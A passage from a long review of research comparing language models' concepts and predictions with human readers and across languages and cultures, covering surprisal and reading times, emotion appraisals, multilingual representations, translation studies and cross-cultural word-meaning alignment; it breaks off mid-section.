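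An invented example shows how a better model can fit reading times worse. Suppose a reader takes 300 milliseconds to read the word "civet", and the regression predicts 200 milliseconds plus 10 for each bit of surprisal. If a small model gives "civet" a probability of about 1 in 1,000, the word's surprisal is about 10 bits and the regression correctly predicts about 300 milliseconds. If a large model has picked up enough clues to give the word a probability of 1 in 8, its surprisal is 3 bits and the prediction is 230 milliseconds, which is 70 milliseconds too short.

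The regression can compensate by giving a large model's surprisals more weight. Oh and colleagues found signs of this, but the extra weight made the predicted reading times too long for common words, where models of all sizes have similar surprisals.

Larger models fit human reading times worse on rare words because they predict these words better than people do. Oh and colleagues examined copies of the Pythia models saved at different points in training. For roughly the first 1,000 training steps, learning to predict rare words improved the models' fit to reading times. After that, the models kept getting better at predicting rare words, but their fit worsened, most steeply for the largest models.

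On this measure, agreement with people rises and then falls, which complicates the prediction that it should rise with the amount of relevant data until it reaches the ceiling. Agreement among models shows nearly the opposite pattern. The Pythia runs that Fehlauer and colleagues compared diverged early in training and then, in all but the smallest models, slowly converged. The comparison is loose because the texts and measures differ, but it suggests that models can become more like each other while becoming less like human readers.

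The larger models predicted better partly because they made better use of distant context. When Oh and colleagues limited the models to the last few dozen words or fewer, surprisal on rare words rose more for the larger ones. But the larger models still predicted better with only nine tokens of context, so they had also learned stronger associations between nearby words.

"Rare" is relative here too, because the rarest fifth of the running words includes many that are moderately familiar. In the imaginary million-word text used earlier to illustrate Zipf's law, that fifth would begin at about the 6,000th most common word, which occurs around 15 times. The study also covers only English. It offers good evidence about the less common words of ordinary prose, but much less about words that most readers have never seen.

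Oh and Linzen (2025) argue in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* that language models exceed human readers in two kinds of memory. The first is long-term memory for what they have read. An English-speaking child has encountered at most about 100 million words by the age of 12, whereas the language model Llama 3 trained on as many as 15 trillion, 150,000 times as many. Given the words "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", a model is likely to predict "Tupelo", but many readers never knew his birthplace or have forgotten it. The second is short-term memory for the current text. A model can retrieve a word from thousands of words earlier, while a reader forgets most of the exact wording.

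Oh and Linzen also think that people's expectations are less specific than a model's. A reader who does not know where Presley was born still expects a city, but finds several plausible. Training a model to predict the exact word encourages it to concentrate its probability on one. They describe their evidence as preliminary, because researchers have mostly analysed natural texts after the fact. They propose asking readers what they knew about a subject and then checking whether that knowledge explains their reading times.

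In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) dispute the finding that larger models are less like human readers, because the studies behind it took surprisal only from a model's final layer. A technique called the logit lens converts the activations of an earlier layer directly into next-word probabilities, as if the remaining layers did not exist. The researchers applied this technique and a refined version of it to 21 models and 15 sets of measurements, including reading times and brain responses.

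At each model's best layer, larger models fitted people at least as well as smaller ones did. Many inner layers fitted well, not just the best one. For several measures of reading time, around four-fifths of the inner layers in most of the larger models beat the best final-layer score in the same family, at least with the simpler version of the technique. The inner layers also reduced the errors most on longer and less frequent words, which Oh and colleagues had identified as the source of the problem.

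There were exceptions. On one dataset from a task in which readers choose which of two words continues a sentence, larger models still fitted worse whichever layer the researchers used. In a test of multilingual models on 13 languages, larger models also still fitted worse in several.

The two sides disagree less about the facts than the titles of their papers suggest. Kuribayashi and colleagues found that early layers make predictions like those of a very simple model that looks only at the preceding word. Early layers may match human readers because they have not yet used the distant context and detailed knowledge that make the final prediction so accurate. If so, large models would contain something like a human reader's expectations and go beyond them in later layers. But a model's output comes from its final layer, so users see the less human-like prediction.

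Reading times are also an indirect measure of concepts. A model that gives the word "civet" a high probability might still place civets among other animals much as people do. Neither study includes the strongest current models; the largest model in both has 66 billion parameters and dates from 2022.

### Medical concepts and expert readers

An average reader is the least appropriate comparison in specialised fields, where the readers who matter are experts. Oh and Linzen describe a 2026 study by Iza Škrjanec and Vera Demberg that took expertise into account. Training language models on some text from biology and physics textbooks made them better at predicting how people with the relevant expertise read, but training them on too much of it made them worse again. The same rise and fall thus seems to occur with experts. With more training, a model may go from predicting technical words less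 well than a specialist to easily predicting words that would still slow a specialist down.

Scarcity has a much more familiar effect in clinical records. Hospitals and researchers use a standard vocabulary called SNOMED CT to label the diagnoses, symptoms and procedures in medical notes. In *SNOMED CT Concept Recommendation from Masked Clinical Context*, Noori (2026) tested how well a program could recover a label when the words that referred to it were missing. Medically trained annotators had labelled 272 hospital discharge summaries. Noori trained the program on 204 of them and tested it on the other 68.

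The paper gives the made-up example "The patient developed acute kidney injury after surgery and creatinine increased." The program receives this sentence with "acute kidney injury" blanked out, along with up to 350 characters on either side. It then ranks all 5,317 labels from the training notes by how closely each label's profile matches this context. A profile is an average of the word counts from the contexts where the label appeared in training, with more weight on words that few contexts share.

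The results depended strongly on how many training notes contained the label:

| Training notes containing the label | Correct label in the top ten | Median rank of the correct label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 or 2 | 7.7% | 991 |
| 3 to 10 | 16.6% | 174 |
| More than 10 | 43.9% | 14 |

The program does not simply favour common labels, since a method that always listed the most common ones had the right answer in its top ten only 5 per cent of the time. A better explanation is that one or two examples give a poor profile of a label, which is the lopsided sampling described in the noise calculation. Two-thirds of the labels in the training notes appeared in only one or two notes. In 9.7 per cent of the test cases, the label never appeared in training, so the program could not have suggested it.

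These figures describe a purpose-built recommender that learned from 204 documents. Noori did not test a language model, and one trained on medical textbooks would start with far more knowledge of a rare condition. A label that appears in only one of these documents may also be common in medicine as a whole. The study therefore shows how scarce examples affect a system with no other source of knowledge, and its figures should not be applied to current language models.

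The study also did not measure how well people could do the same task. The annotators read the complete notes, but the program had to guess what was missing. A doctor given the same blanked-out text might often guess a common complication and miss a rare one, because the surrounding words fit both. Part of the drop from 43.9 to 7.7 per cent could therefore come from the difficulty of the guess. Asking a few clinicians to fill in the same blanks would show how much of the drop this explains.

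### Emotion concepts

Models and people organise emotion concepts such as "guilt" and "pride" differently. These words are common in English text, so scarcity should not explain the difference. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025), in its 2026 version, compares eight language models with 72 people in the United States on 270 short scenarios covering 15 emotions. In each scenario, the reader imagines a recent event and is told which emotion they felt. Participants and models then rated the event from 1 to 11 on 17 questions psychologists use to describe how people appraise a situation, such as how pleasant it was or how much effort it took.

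For each emotion, a model's ratings form a cloud of points, with one point for each scenario and one dimension for each question. People's ratings form a similar cloud. The researchers measured how far apart two clouds were with the 2-Wasserstein distance. For clouds with the same number of points, it is

*W*₂ = √( min over all pairings of the mean of ‖*p* − *q*‖² )

where a pairing matches each point *p* in one cloud with a different point *q* in the other. The distance is small if some pairing puts every point near its partner. Unlike a comparison of averages, it reflects how widely each cloud spreads.

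Models and people arranged the emotions in broadly similar ways. But for every model, scenarios within one emotion lay closer together than they did for people, and different emotions lay further apart. A simple classifier for identifying the emotion from the ratings scored between 0.63 and 0.80 on the models' ratings and only 0.26 on people's, where 1 is perfect. The two most recent commercial models, GPT 5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, were among those with the sharpest boundaries between emotions.

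The models also agreed with one another more closely on each emotion than random groups of people did. This is similar to how models share wrong answers, although questions about feelings often have no wrong answer. Models from the same company were not noticeably more alike than models from different companies, so the researchers suspected that the similarity comes from the web text all of them learn from.

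Some of the difference between groups of people may be noise. After the researchers discarded poor-quality responses, each scenario had fewer than four ratings per question on average. Dividing those among eight groups, to match the eight models, leaves less than one rating per scenario in each group, and with so few ratings the groups would differ more by chance. The researchers report that their results hold when they control for this. The scenarios may also be more typical of each emotion than real events are, because a language model wrote many of them before people checked and edited them.

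When the researchers split the participants into two random halves, the halves' average ratings for each emotion correlated at 0.91, so people share an idea of what guilt, for example, is usually like. They agreed much less about individual scenarios. These differences were partly consistent, since someone who differed from others on half of the scenarios tended to differ in the same way on the rest.

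A model can match people's general idea of guilt and still misjudge an unusual instance, because it treats each instance as more typical than people do. If someone feels guilty about surviving an accident in which they did nothing wrong, a model that associates guilt with responsibility may misjudge how they see the accident. The mistake would barely change an average over many scenarios.

The models kept their sharper boundaries both when the researchers left out the name of the emotion and when they asked the models to answer as people of various nationalities. Asking the models to adopt different personalities made their answers more varied, but the personalities that added the most variety also moved the answers further from the participants'.

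The researchers also examined saved copies of one open model, OLMo 3, from different stages of training. After the first stage, in which the model learns to predict web text, variation within each emotion was already lower than in people. The wide separation between emotions appeared later, after further training on material rich in reasoning but before the developers trained the model to behave as an assistant. At least in this model, then, assistant training did not cause the difference, and adding more text of the same kind would not obviously remove it.

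## Evidence from languages with little training text

Swahili speakers use *mvua*, their word for rain, about as often as English speakers use "rain", but language models are usually trained on far fewer sentences that contain it. Everyday words in languages with little training text therefore let researchers study how that scarcity affects the way models handle ordinary concepts.

Most of this research compares how one model represents the same meaning in two languages. Such agreement between languages matters for both model–model and model–human agreement, though it is distinct from them. If a model places the Swahili word *mvua* close to "rain", it can apply what it has read about rain in English to Swahili text. This helps it agree with Swahili speakers only to the extent that they mean by *mvua* what English speakers mean by "rain".

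Several of the studies use FLORES-200, a collection of translated sentences introduced in *No Language Left Behind* (2022). Its 3,001 sentences come from English-language Wikimedia projects. Professional translators translated them into more than 200 languages, and native speakers reviewed the translations. Because every sentence was first written in English, the collection contains only ideas that English can express and that translators managed to express in the other languages. It is therefore suitable for testing the scarcity explanation but poor for testing the no-counterpart explanation.

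### Thirty-one languages inside one model

Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2025), in *High-Dimensional Interlingual Representations of Large Language Models*, took 31 languages from FLORES-200, of which 18 count as high-resource and 13 as low-resource. They gave the same sentences in each language to models from four families (Aya Expanse, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5) and checked whether the same neurons responded in the same way. A neuron here is a single entry in a layer's list of activation values. For a layer with *d* neurons, the score for two languages is

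average correlation = (1/*d*) · Σ corr(*a*_i, *b*_i)

where *a*_i lists the activations of neuron *i* on the sentences in one language, and *b*_i lists its activations on their translations.

Pairs of high-resource languages correlated strongly, and pairs that included a low-resource language correlated less. The size of the gap depended on the model. In the middle layers of Aya Expanse, only pairs of high-resource languages and pairs from the same region averaged a correlation above 0.5, while in Gemma 2 all the groups did.

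The comparison can't separate the effect of resource level from that of language family. Fourteen of the 18 high-resource languages are Indo-European, compared with four of the 13 low-resource ones, and languages from the same family also correlated more strongly with each other. Wilie and colleagues acknowledge that this imbalance may explain part of the difference. The resource labels are also rough, since the study counts Swahili as high-resource and Thai as low-resource.

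Cantonese is an exception. It was the only low-resource language among the ten most strongly correlated pairs in any of the models. It was always paired with Mandarin, and that pair ranked first in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. A language with little training text can apparently still show strong correlations if a close relative with a similar written form has plenty.

Later training can also weaken the links between languages. When Wilie and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 on mathematics problems in English alone, its accuracy rose from 17.6 to 43.2 per cent in English but fell from 11.6 to 6.4 per cent on the same problems in Bengali. They then repeated the training with the first 12 layers frozen, so that only later layers could change. This time accuracy in Bengali rose to 20.4 per cent, and accuracy in English was slightly higher than before. Both versions of the model had been trained on the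 same amount of Bengali text, so a shortage of it can't explain the difference.

### Core vocabulary in a translation model

The context in a sentence can hide how poorly a model handles a single word. *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (Mathewson, 2026) examined single words in NLLB-200, Meta's translation model for 200 languages. The study used a small version of the model, with 600 million parameters, and covered 101 concepts in 135 languages. The concepts come from the linguist Morris Swadesh's 1952 list of basic vocabulary, which includes words for body parts, family members and natural phenomena.

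Mathewson inserted each word into the English sentence "I saw a ___ near the river" and recorded the model's vector for that word. A concept's convergence is the average cosine similarity between its vectors over all pairs of languages:

*C* = [2 / (*N*(*N* − 1))] · Σ cos(*e*_ℓ, *e*_m)

where *N* is the number of languages, *e*_ℓ is the vector for the word in language ℓ, and the sum covers each pair of languages once. With 135 languages there are 9,045 pairs. Vectors in language models tend to point in broadly the same direction whatever they represent, which inflates every cosine, so the study first removed the directions along which all the vectors varied most.

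The mean over the 101 concepts was 0.58, with "night" highest at 0.91 and "louse" lowest at 0.12. The type of concept made a considerable difference:

| Type of concept | Mean convergence |
| --- | --- |
| People | 0.77 |
| Nature | 0.72 |
| Animals | 0.60 |
| Properties | 0.57 |
| Body parts | 0.55 |
| Actions | 0.54 |
| Other | 0.54 |
| Pronouns and words such as "this" | 0.45 |

Pronouns are extremely common, so rarity does not explain their low score. Mathewson points out that languages differ in what their pronouns mark. Some have separate words for a "we" that includes the listener and a "we" that does not. "Louse" is rare in modern web text, so scarcity could explain its low score. A few other low scores may come from the word list. English "bark" can refer to a tree or a dog, and "lie" to a position or a falsehood, so an English label may not identify the same concept in every language.

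The English sentence raised the scores. Mean convergence fell to 0.45 when the model received each word alone, although the ranking of concepts stayed much the same. Mathewson also excluded six languages, including Tibetan and Balinese, because their vectors were extreme outliers. Excluding them is reasonable for describing the general pattern, but it removes some of the languages where agreement may be worst.

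Both the vocabulary and the model favoured agreement. Swadesh chose core concepts that almost every language has a word for, and languages seldom borrow these words from each other. The model's developers trained it specifically to translate. The mean of 0.58 is therefore probably closer to the best case for ordinary words than to what one should expect for a rare word such as "civet".

### The effect of splitting words into tokens

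Mathewson compared 52 nouns from the core list with 60 other nouns, such as "hammer", "basket" and "spider", in 39 languages. Mean convergence was 0.75 for the core nouns and 0.65 for the others. Similar spelling across languages could not explain this difference, since it was about equal in the two groups. Spelling did matter for a third group, modern loanwords such as "coffee" and "radio", which many languages spell alike and which scored higher than the core list.

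Tokenisation, the division of words into the fragments that a model processes, seems to explain the core nouns' advantage. NLLB-200 has 256,000 tokens for 200 languages. It can represent a short, common word with a single token, but it must split a longer or rarer word into several, whose vectors the study then averages. Core nouns averaged 1.73 tokens each, and the other nouns averaged 2.21. Once Mathewson controlled for the number of tokens, the core nouns no longer had a significant advantage.

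This doesn't establish that splitting a word causes the weaker agreement. Tokenisers keep common strings whole, so the number of tokens in a word partly reflects how often it appears in the text used to build the vocabulary. The analysis did not control for word frequency separately. Within the core list, the number of tokens explained less than 4 per cent of the variation between concepts, and pronouns scored badly even though they needed few tokens.

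In the same study, the average distance from a language's words to those of the other languages was 0.24 for 40 high-resource languages and 0.30 for the 95 others. The difference is statistically clear but modest, at least for this vocabulary.

Some disagreement between languages is also harmless. The vectors for each language's words tend to be shifted together in one direction, which lowers the similarity between languages without changing which words are neighbours within each. For words presented alone, the shift accounted for 26 per cent of the variation in the vectors, while the concepts accounted for 45 per cent. Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, likewise found that models represent the identity of a language largely separately from other information, though less cleanly for closely related languages. They studied only eight Germanic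 and Romance languages, all with plenty of text.

The remaining 30 per cent of the variation in NLLB-200 was specific to a particular concept in a particular language. This share would include any real differences in meaning, but also noise and mistranslations.

### When shared concepts form during training

In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model uses the same representation in different languages, which similar vectors alone don't show. They transplanted concepts from one translation task into another. For example, they might average the activations that represent "mill" while a model translates the word from Spanish to English and from Polish to Russian. They then ask the model to translate the Estonian word for "skirt" into French, but replace its activations for that word with the averaged ones. If the model answers *moulin*, French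 for "mill", the transplanted activations must carry the concept in a form that does not depend on the original languages.

The researchers repeated the test on 26 copies of EuroLLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, saved at different points in its training. They used 256 pairs of nouns in languages that made up very different shares of the training text. English made up half of the text for most of training, Spanish and French about 6 per cent each, Mandarin 3 to 4 per cent, Russian and Polish 2 to 3 per cent each, and Estonian and Finnish about 1 per cent each. The developers did not deliberately include Cantonese, Swahili or Welsh.

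The transplants worked early in training, so the model did not seem to build separate concepts for each language first and merge them later. How well they worked depended more on the language of the answer than on the input language. Compared with ordinary translation, transplants helped most when the answer was in English, less in Mandarin and least in Russian. A model may therefore have a usable concept but be less able to produce the word for it in a less familiar language.

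For the last tenth of training, the developers switched from translated text that mostly paired English with one other language to texts translated into several languages at once. Translation of single words improved during this stage, particularly for Polish, Russian, Finnish and Estonian. Körner and colleagues suggest that the new texts helped to align the languages. But the developers raised the share of high-quality text, such as books and Wikipedia, from 9 to 34 per cent at the same time, so it's impossible to tell from the study which change was responsible.

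The model also did worse on rare words within the shared space. For answers in English, it almost always got the most frequent words right from early on, but there was hardly any point at which it got some infrequent words right. For the rarest words, transplants into French–English and Spanish–English translation produced more errors than ordinary translation did. A concept averaged over several languages seems to be a poor substitute when the model's version of it is weak in each language.

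The averaging also favoured the meaning that the languages shared. Spanish *mañana* can mean "morning" or "tomorrow", and EuroLLM normally translated it as "morning". After a transplant from other languages, it chose "tomorrow". Many of the mistakes were close in meaning to the correct word, and broader terms, such as "drink" for "liquor", were more common than narrower ones. If this happened with *plʔeŋ*, the shared representation would keep "bad smell" and lose the connection to tigers, but the study tested no words of this kind.

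Even the low-resource languages in this study have a lot of training text compared with most of the world's languages. EuroLLM was trained on about 4 trillion tokens, and 1 per cent of that is roughly 40 billion. The model largely failed to translate Swahili and Welsh but translated Cantonese fairly well, which Körner and colleagues attribute to Cantonese's similarity to Mandarin.

### Models that each learned one language

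When a model is trained on many languages, training favours representations shared between them because sharing saves space. Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) removed this pressure in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* by comparing models that had each learned a single language. This is a demanding test of agreement between models, since they shared neither text nor vocabulary.

The main comparison used small models from the Goldfish family in nine languages, including English, French, German, Chinese, Arabic and Hindi. Each was trained on about 1,000 megabytes of text, adjusted for how many bytes its language needs to convey the same information. The researchers used CKA, the global measure described earlier, to measure agreement on translated sentences. On FLORES-200, the average score was 0.78 when sentences were matched with their translations and 0.17 when the same sentences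 were shuffled.

Agreement was much weaker for individual words than for whole sentences. It averaged 0.38 between words and their translations, though shuffling reduced this to 0.03. Much of the agreement between sentences may therefore come from their general subject.

Zhou and colleagues then looked for a rotation that would turn one model's representations into another's. They fitted it on some translated sentences and tested it on others. With the rotation, the closest match in the second language was the correct translation for 89 per cent of the test sentences, compared with 0.2 per cent without it.

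The same rotation could move facts between models. In one test, researchers asked the German model for a country's capital while replacing its representation of that country with the English model's representation of another. This raised the probability that the German model assigned to the other country's capital in 85 per cent of cases, compared with 98 per cent when the replacement came from the German model itself and about 50 per cent when it was random. Any rise counted as a success, even if the model did not give that capital as its answer.

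The low-resource languages appear only in a smaller test, which paired the English model with models for Tagalog, Swahili, Northern Uzbek and Amharic. At the middle layer, the gap between the scores for matched and shuffled sentences was 0.55 to 0.59 for the first three. At the last layer, the gap was 0.62 for English and French and 0.59 for English and Chinese. Amharic had a gap of only about 0.4, because its matched score was as high as the others, at 0.81, but its shuffled score was 0.41. The researchers did not test the rotation or the transfer of facts on any of the four.

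Tagalog, Swahili and Uzbek have little training text available worldwide, but in this experiment their models had the same 1,000-megabyte allowance as the English one. Their near-normal results are good evidence that scarce text explains the weaker agreement, since most of the disadvantage seems to disappear when the amount of text is equal. Agreement in the main nine languages also rose steadily as the training text grew from 5 to 1,000 megabytes, although the models trained on more text were larger.

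However, agreement still varied when the amount of text was equal. English and German scored 0.82, while Chinese and Arabic scored only 0.64. The difference in grammar between two languages was the best single predictor of agreement, with a rank correlation of −0.64.

### Whether the shared space leans towards English

In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) argue that any space that languages share in a model follows the concepts of the language that supplied most of the text, rather than being neutral between them. They used the logit lens to see which words the earlier layers would predict. While Llama 3.1 was writing a French sentence about a boat on a lake, its middle layers predicted "water", "lake" and "sun" before the final layers produced *eau*, *lac* and *soleil*. Small grammatical words such as *du* did not first appear in English.

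The researchers measured how often this happened in text from four models. When the models wrote Mandarin, the English equivalent appeared in earlier layers for 71 per cent of words in Gemma 2 and 41 per cent in Aya 23, a model designed for many languages. Some cases in the European languages are ambiguous because the word is spelled the same in English, as with Dutch *water*.

Schut and colleagues also tried to steer the models towards a topic by adding a vector for that topic to the models' activations. Vectors derived from English sentences worked better than those derived from the language the model was writing in. They argue that the source language should make little difference in a language-neutral space.

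In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) argue that language models represent some concepts in a way that isn't specific to one language. They used sparse autoencoders to study how Llama 3 and Aya 23 represent grammatical categories such as number, gender and tense in 23 languages. For each category and language, they found the 32 features that most influenced a classifier trained to detect the category. Up to half of these features were the same across languages. One feature was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages that mark it. Removing the features shared by two or more languages reduced the classifiers' accuracy nearly to chance.

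The two sides' findings are partly compatible. Brinkmann and colleagues acknowledge that the shared concepts probably lean towards English-like representations. They studied grammar, while Schut and colleagues found the English detour mainly in nouns and verbs. Each method is also biased towards the conclusion drawn from it. The logit lens expresses activations as words, so even a neutral representation of water might come out as "water" in a model trained mostly on English. The autoencoders learned their features from mostly English text, so they may have missed features found in other languages but not in English, although they did reconstruct other languages well.

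The transplant experiments provide a more direct comparison. Körner and colleagues took concepts either from English alone or from an average of other languages. The English concepts worked best at first for answers in English, but the averaged ones worked as well or better for answers in Mandarin or Russian. The separately trained models also show that languages can produce similar arrangements without English as an intermediary, since the Chinese and Arabic models were trained on almost no English.

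It seems most likely that models lean moderately towards English, and the lean probably varies with the mixture of languages in training. English steering vectors could have an advantage because other languages are scarcer in the training text, and a model trained on more English can form a cleaner vector from it. For unusual concepts, the important question is how models handle a distinction that English does not make. Schut and colleagues can't answer it, because their other languages were French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, and every word they tested had an English equivalent.

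### Language family, resources and writing system

Translation tests cover many more languages than studies of representations do. Lian, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LingBench++*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model that is now several generations old, translate FLORES-200 sentences between English and the other languages. Hsieh and Lian use the results to argue that scarcity is not the whole explanation for poor translation. They rely on a statistic that gives the share of the variation in translation quality that lies between groups of languages:

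*η*² = variation between groups / total variation

For translation out of English, language family and resource class each had a value of 0.41. The value for writing system, 0.17, was not statistically significant. Hsieh and Lian reason that writing system should have mattered if models failed because they had seen too little of a language's written form.

The equal figures for family and resources can mislead, because *η*² rises with the number of groups even if the grouping is meaningless. With *g* groups and *n* languages, chance alone gives an average of (*g* − 1)/(*n* − 1). If 204 languages fall into 30 families and six resource classes, chance would give about 0.14 for family and 0.02 for resources, so resource class would be the stronger predictor despite the identical scores. With about 30 writing systems, 0.17 would be close to the chance level.

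The test was also small, with ten sentences per language and a single run. The analyses looked at family, resources and writing system one at a time, so they can't show whether family still matters among languages with equal resources. This limitation is serious when the well-resourced languages come mostly from one family, as in the 31-language comparison. Lian and colleagues warn that writing system is confounded with resources. Many writing systems are also used by only one language, which makes a real effect hard to detect.

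Failures to produce a usable translation were about ten times as common when translating from English as when translating into it. This matches the pattern in EuroLLM, where the language of the answer mattered more than the language of the question. A poor translation into a low-resource language may therefore be due more to difficulty writing the language than to a missing concept.

The same project produced LOBSTER, a set of 96 puzzles from the International Linguistics Olympiad, a contest for secondary school students. In one puzzle, the solver gets nine forms of the verb "to give" in Ubykh, whose last fully fluent speaker died in 1992, and has to work out others. Each puzzle contains all the information needed to solve it, so in principle it shouldn't matter how much text in the language a model was trained on. Average scores for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro still varied widely by language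 family, from 0.64 for Turkic and 0.55 for Indo-European languages to 0.29 for Papuan and 0.25 for South American ones.

Hsieh and Lian think this fits the idea that models do worse on languages whose structure is unlike that of their training data. But the highest average, 0.70, was for language isolates, which have no known relatives. The 96 puzzles cover more than 90 languages, so each family has only a few, and some families may have had harder puzzles. Lian and colleagues add that resources may explain part of the pattern, because some of the languages could have been in a model's training data. The scores also measure reasoning about grammar, which is only loosely related to whether models and people share a concept.

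### Yami and its apparent relatives

Yami, also called Tao, is an endangered language of Orchid Island in Taiwan, where the Tao people number about 5,000. It belongs to the Austronesian family, along with Filipino, Malagasy and Maori. Hsieh and Lian compared how nine models responded internally to Yami and to eleven other languages. In every model, the three languages that produced activity most similar to Yami's were Austronesian. In one version of Qwen 3, for example, the similarity to Yami's activity was 0.89 for Malagasy, 0.77 for Mandarin and 0.76 for English.

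The apparent family resemblance in the models' results may simply reflect how little web text these languages have. In a wider comparison of 16 languages, a language's distance from Yami had a correlation of 0.88 with the logarithm of how much web text it has. Yoruba, Igbo and Hausa, three African languages unrelated to Yami, were about as close to it as its relatives were. Indonesian, which is Austronesian but has abundant text, grouped with the well-resourced languages. Language family may still have some effect, but the evidence for it was not statistically reliable.

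The low-resource languages may look similar inside the models mainly because the models have learned them poorly. Similarly, the scientific models described earlier converged on uninformative representations of molecules unlike those in their training data. Similarity between two low-resource languages inside a model is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned the concepts they share.

Hsieh and Lian also tested whether the resemblance could help translation between Yami and Chinese. They used an established method to find neurons that seemed specific to Yami, to related languages or to unrelated ones. They then restricted part of the models' further training to those neurons. This worked no better than choosing the same number of neurons at random. In the most direct test, the average difference was 0.29 BLEU points, with an interval from −0.82 to 1.24. BLEU measures translation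 quality on a scale from 0 to 100.

They call this mismatch a representation–intervention gap because a pattern is visible in a model's activity but the intervention can't make use of it. Nine models are too few to show that the two kinds of neuron are equally useful, and every version also included unrestricted training of another part of the network, which may have accounted for most of the effect. The method may also pick out neurons that register which language is present rather than ones that help to translate it.

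### How far scarcity explains the difference

In a multilingual model, the useful training text for a language includes some of the text in related languages. Cantonese benefits from Mandarin text, and a small Romance language would benefit from Spanish and French text. Language family would therefore predict performance even if every language expressed the same concepts, so an effect of family can reflect scarcity and is not necessarily evidence against it.

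That argument does not work for models trained on one language each, because they can't learn from text in a related language. Related languages still agreed more closely in these models, with the amount of text held equal, so something about the languages themselves must contribute. This could be word order rather than concepts. Word order affects how a sentence representation builds up, and Zhou and colleagues gave later words in each sentence more weight. Two languages could express identical ideas and still show lower agreement because they put the verb in different places.

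Scarcity accounts well for much of the weaker agreement on everyday concepts, but these studies were an easy test of that explanation. They used translations of English sentences and words from lists that have an entry in every language, which left out most cases where the no-counterpart explanation would apply. They also did not compare the models' representations with the judgements of people who speak the low-resource languages. Some of the material for that comparison exists in Multi-SimLex, a collection of 1,888 word pairs rated for similarity that includes Welsh and Swahili. Körner and colleagues took their nouns from it but used only the translations, not the pairs.

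## Evidence from concepts that differ between cultures

Even a model that had learned every language equally well would encounter speakers who categorise the world differently. Korean and Japanese, for example, have separate everyday words for an older and a younger brother, where English has only "brother". Researchers have mapped such differences most thoroughly for kinship and colour. Li, Carstensen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and extending the coverage of spatial categorization data sets*, point out that both fields have standard charts, such as a family tree or a map of visible colours, where researchers can place words from any language. Data sets for each field now cover more than a hundred languages.

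No such chart exists for vocabulary as a whole, so researchers compare a word's neighbours in one language with the neighbours of its translation in another.

### A thousand meanings in 41 languages

Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020), in *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, compared 1,010 common meanings across 41 languages. They took translations from a dictionary-based collection for northern Eurasia and used fastText word vectors trained on each language's Wikipedia.

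One of their examples is English "beautiful" and French *beau*. The words closest to "beautiful" include "colourful", "love" and "delicate". The researchers translate these neighbours into French and check how close each translation is to *beau*:

| Neighbour | Similarity to "beautiful" | French translation | Similarity to *beau* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| colourful | 0.55 | *multicolore* | 0.22 |
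| love | 0.53 | *aimer* | 0.32 |
| delicate | 0.51 | *fin* | 0.20 |

The two sets of similarities correlate at only about 0.16. The lower figures in French do not cause this by themselves, because a correlation ignores a drop that affects every word equally. The pattern has changed: the three words are about equally close in English, but "love" stands out in French. The full calculation uses 100 neighbours. The researchers then start again from the neighbours of *beau* and average the two correlations:

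alignment = ½ · (*r*_English→French + *r*_French→English)

Words for numbers, periods of time and close relatives aligned best, with scores between 0.49 and 0.84. Many other everyday words scored lower, including "food" at 0.42, "dog" at 0.37, "water" at 0.28, "move" at 0.14 and "feather" at 0.12. Thompson and colleagues attribute the difference to how systematically the words in a group relate to each other. A few properties, such as sex and generation, organise the words for close family, and counting in tens fixes how "five" relates to "ten", but no comparable system determines which words are related to "feather".

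The vectors are noisy. Even when the researchers compared English with English, using two different collections of text, the average score was only 0.53. "Thirty" scored 0.98, but "rustle" scored 0. Against that baseline, "dog" aligns fairly well across languages. The scores also matched human judgement only moderately, correlating at 0.33 with people's ratings of how similar 201 Dutch and English translation pairs are in meaning, and at 0.60 when the researchers averaged the ratings within 15 subject areas. The method is therefore a better guide to whole areas of vocabulary than to single words.

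Thompson and colleagues had data on 92 non-linguistic cultural traits for 39 of the societies. Languages of more similar societies had better aligned meanings, even after the researchers allowed for geographical distance and shared linguistic ancestry. Noise would not explain this predictable variation in alignment. However, similar societies may write encyclopedia articles about similar subjects, which would make their words look more alike in meaning than they are.

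### Concrete and abstract words

If everyone perceives the same dogs and rivers, words for concrete things should align better across languages than words for abstract ones. Thompson and colleagues found no significant relationship between concreteness and alignment, but Lewis, Cahill and colleagues (2023) did in *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*. They sorted 10,000 words into ten bands by concreteness and measured how well the distances between words matched across 35 languages. More concrete bands matched better, with a correlation of 0.82 across the ten bands.

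Lewis and colleagues then ran the same test on English essays that 38,500 native speakers of those languages had written for the TOEFL, a test for learners. The essays answered the same questions, so differences in subject matter could not explain much, and no translation was needed. The correlation with concreteness was 0.78. Traces of the writer's native language appeared in the way English words related to one another, even in essays with high marks.

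Thompson and colleagues chose meanings that are easy to translate, so their list probably has few words like "injustice" and "democracy". They also compared each word only with its near neighbours, while Lewis and colleagues drew words from the whole vocabulary and compared all pairs. Lewis and colleagues found that languages agree well on relations within a cluster of related words, such as "earth" and "sun", and much less on relations between clusters, such as astronomy and religion. Concreteness may therefore matter most for the distant relations that the earlier study left out. A correlation across ten averages is also weak evidence about individual words, and Lewis and colleagues accept that concreteness explains only part of the variation.

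The finding about clusters is relevant to unusual concepts because some of them link distant subjects. *Plʔeŋ*, for example, connects smells with tigers. A model could have sensible clusters of smells and of predators but lack the connection between them.

### Basic concepts in 81 languages

A broader comparison appeared in October 2026. Wang, Qin and Liu (2026), in *Where Meanings Converge and Diverge*, used representational similarity analysis to compare 196 basic concepts in 81 languages. Instead of separate vectors for each language, they used two multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-R-large. They found that relations among "socio-cultural" concepts were more similar across languages than relations among concepts of nature and motion, in both models:

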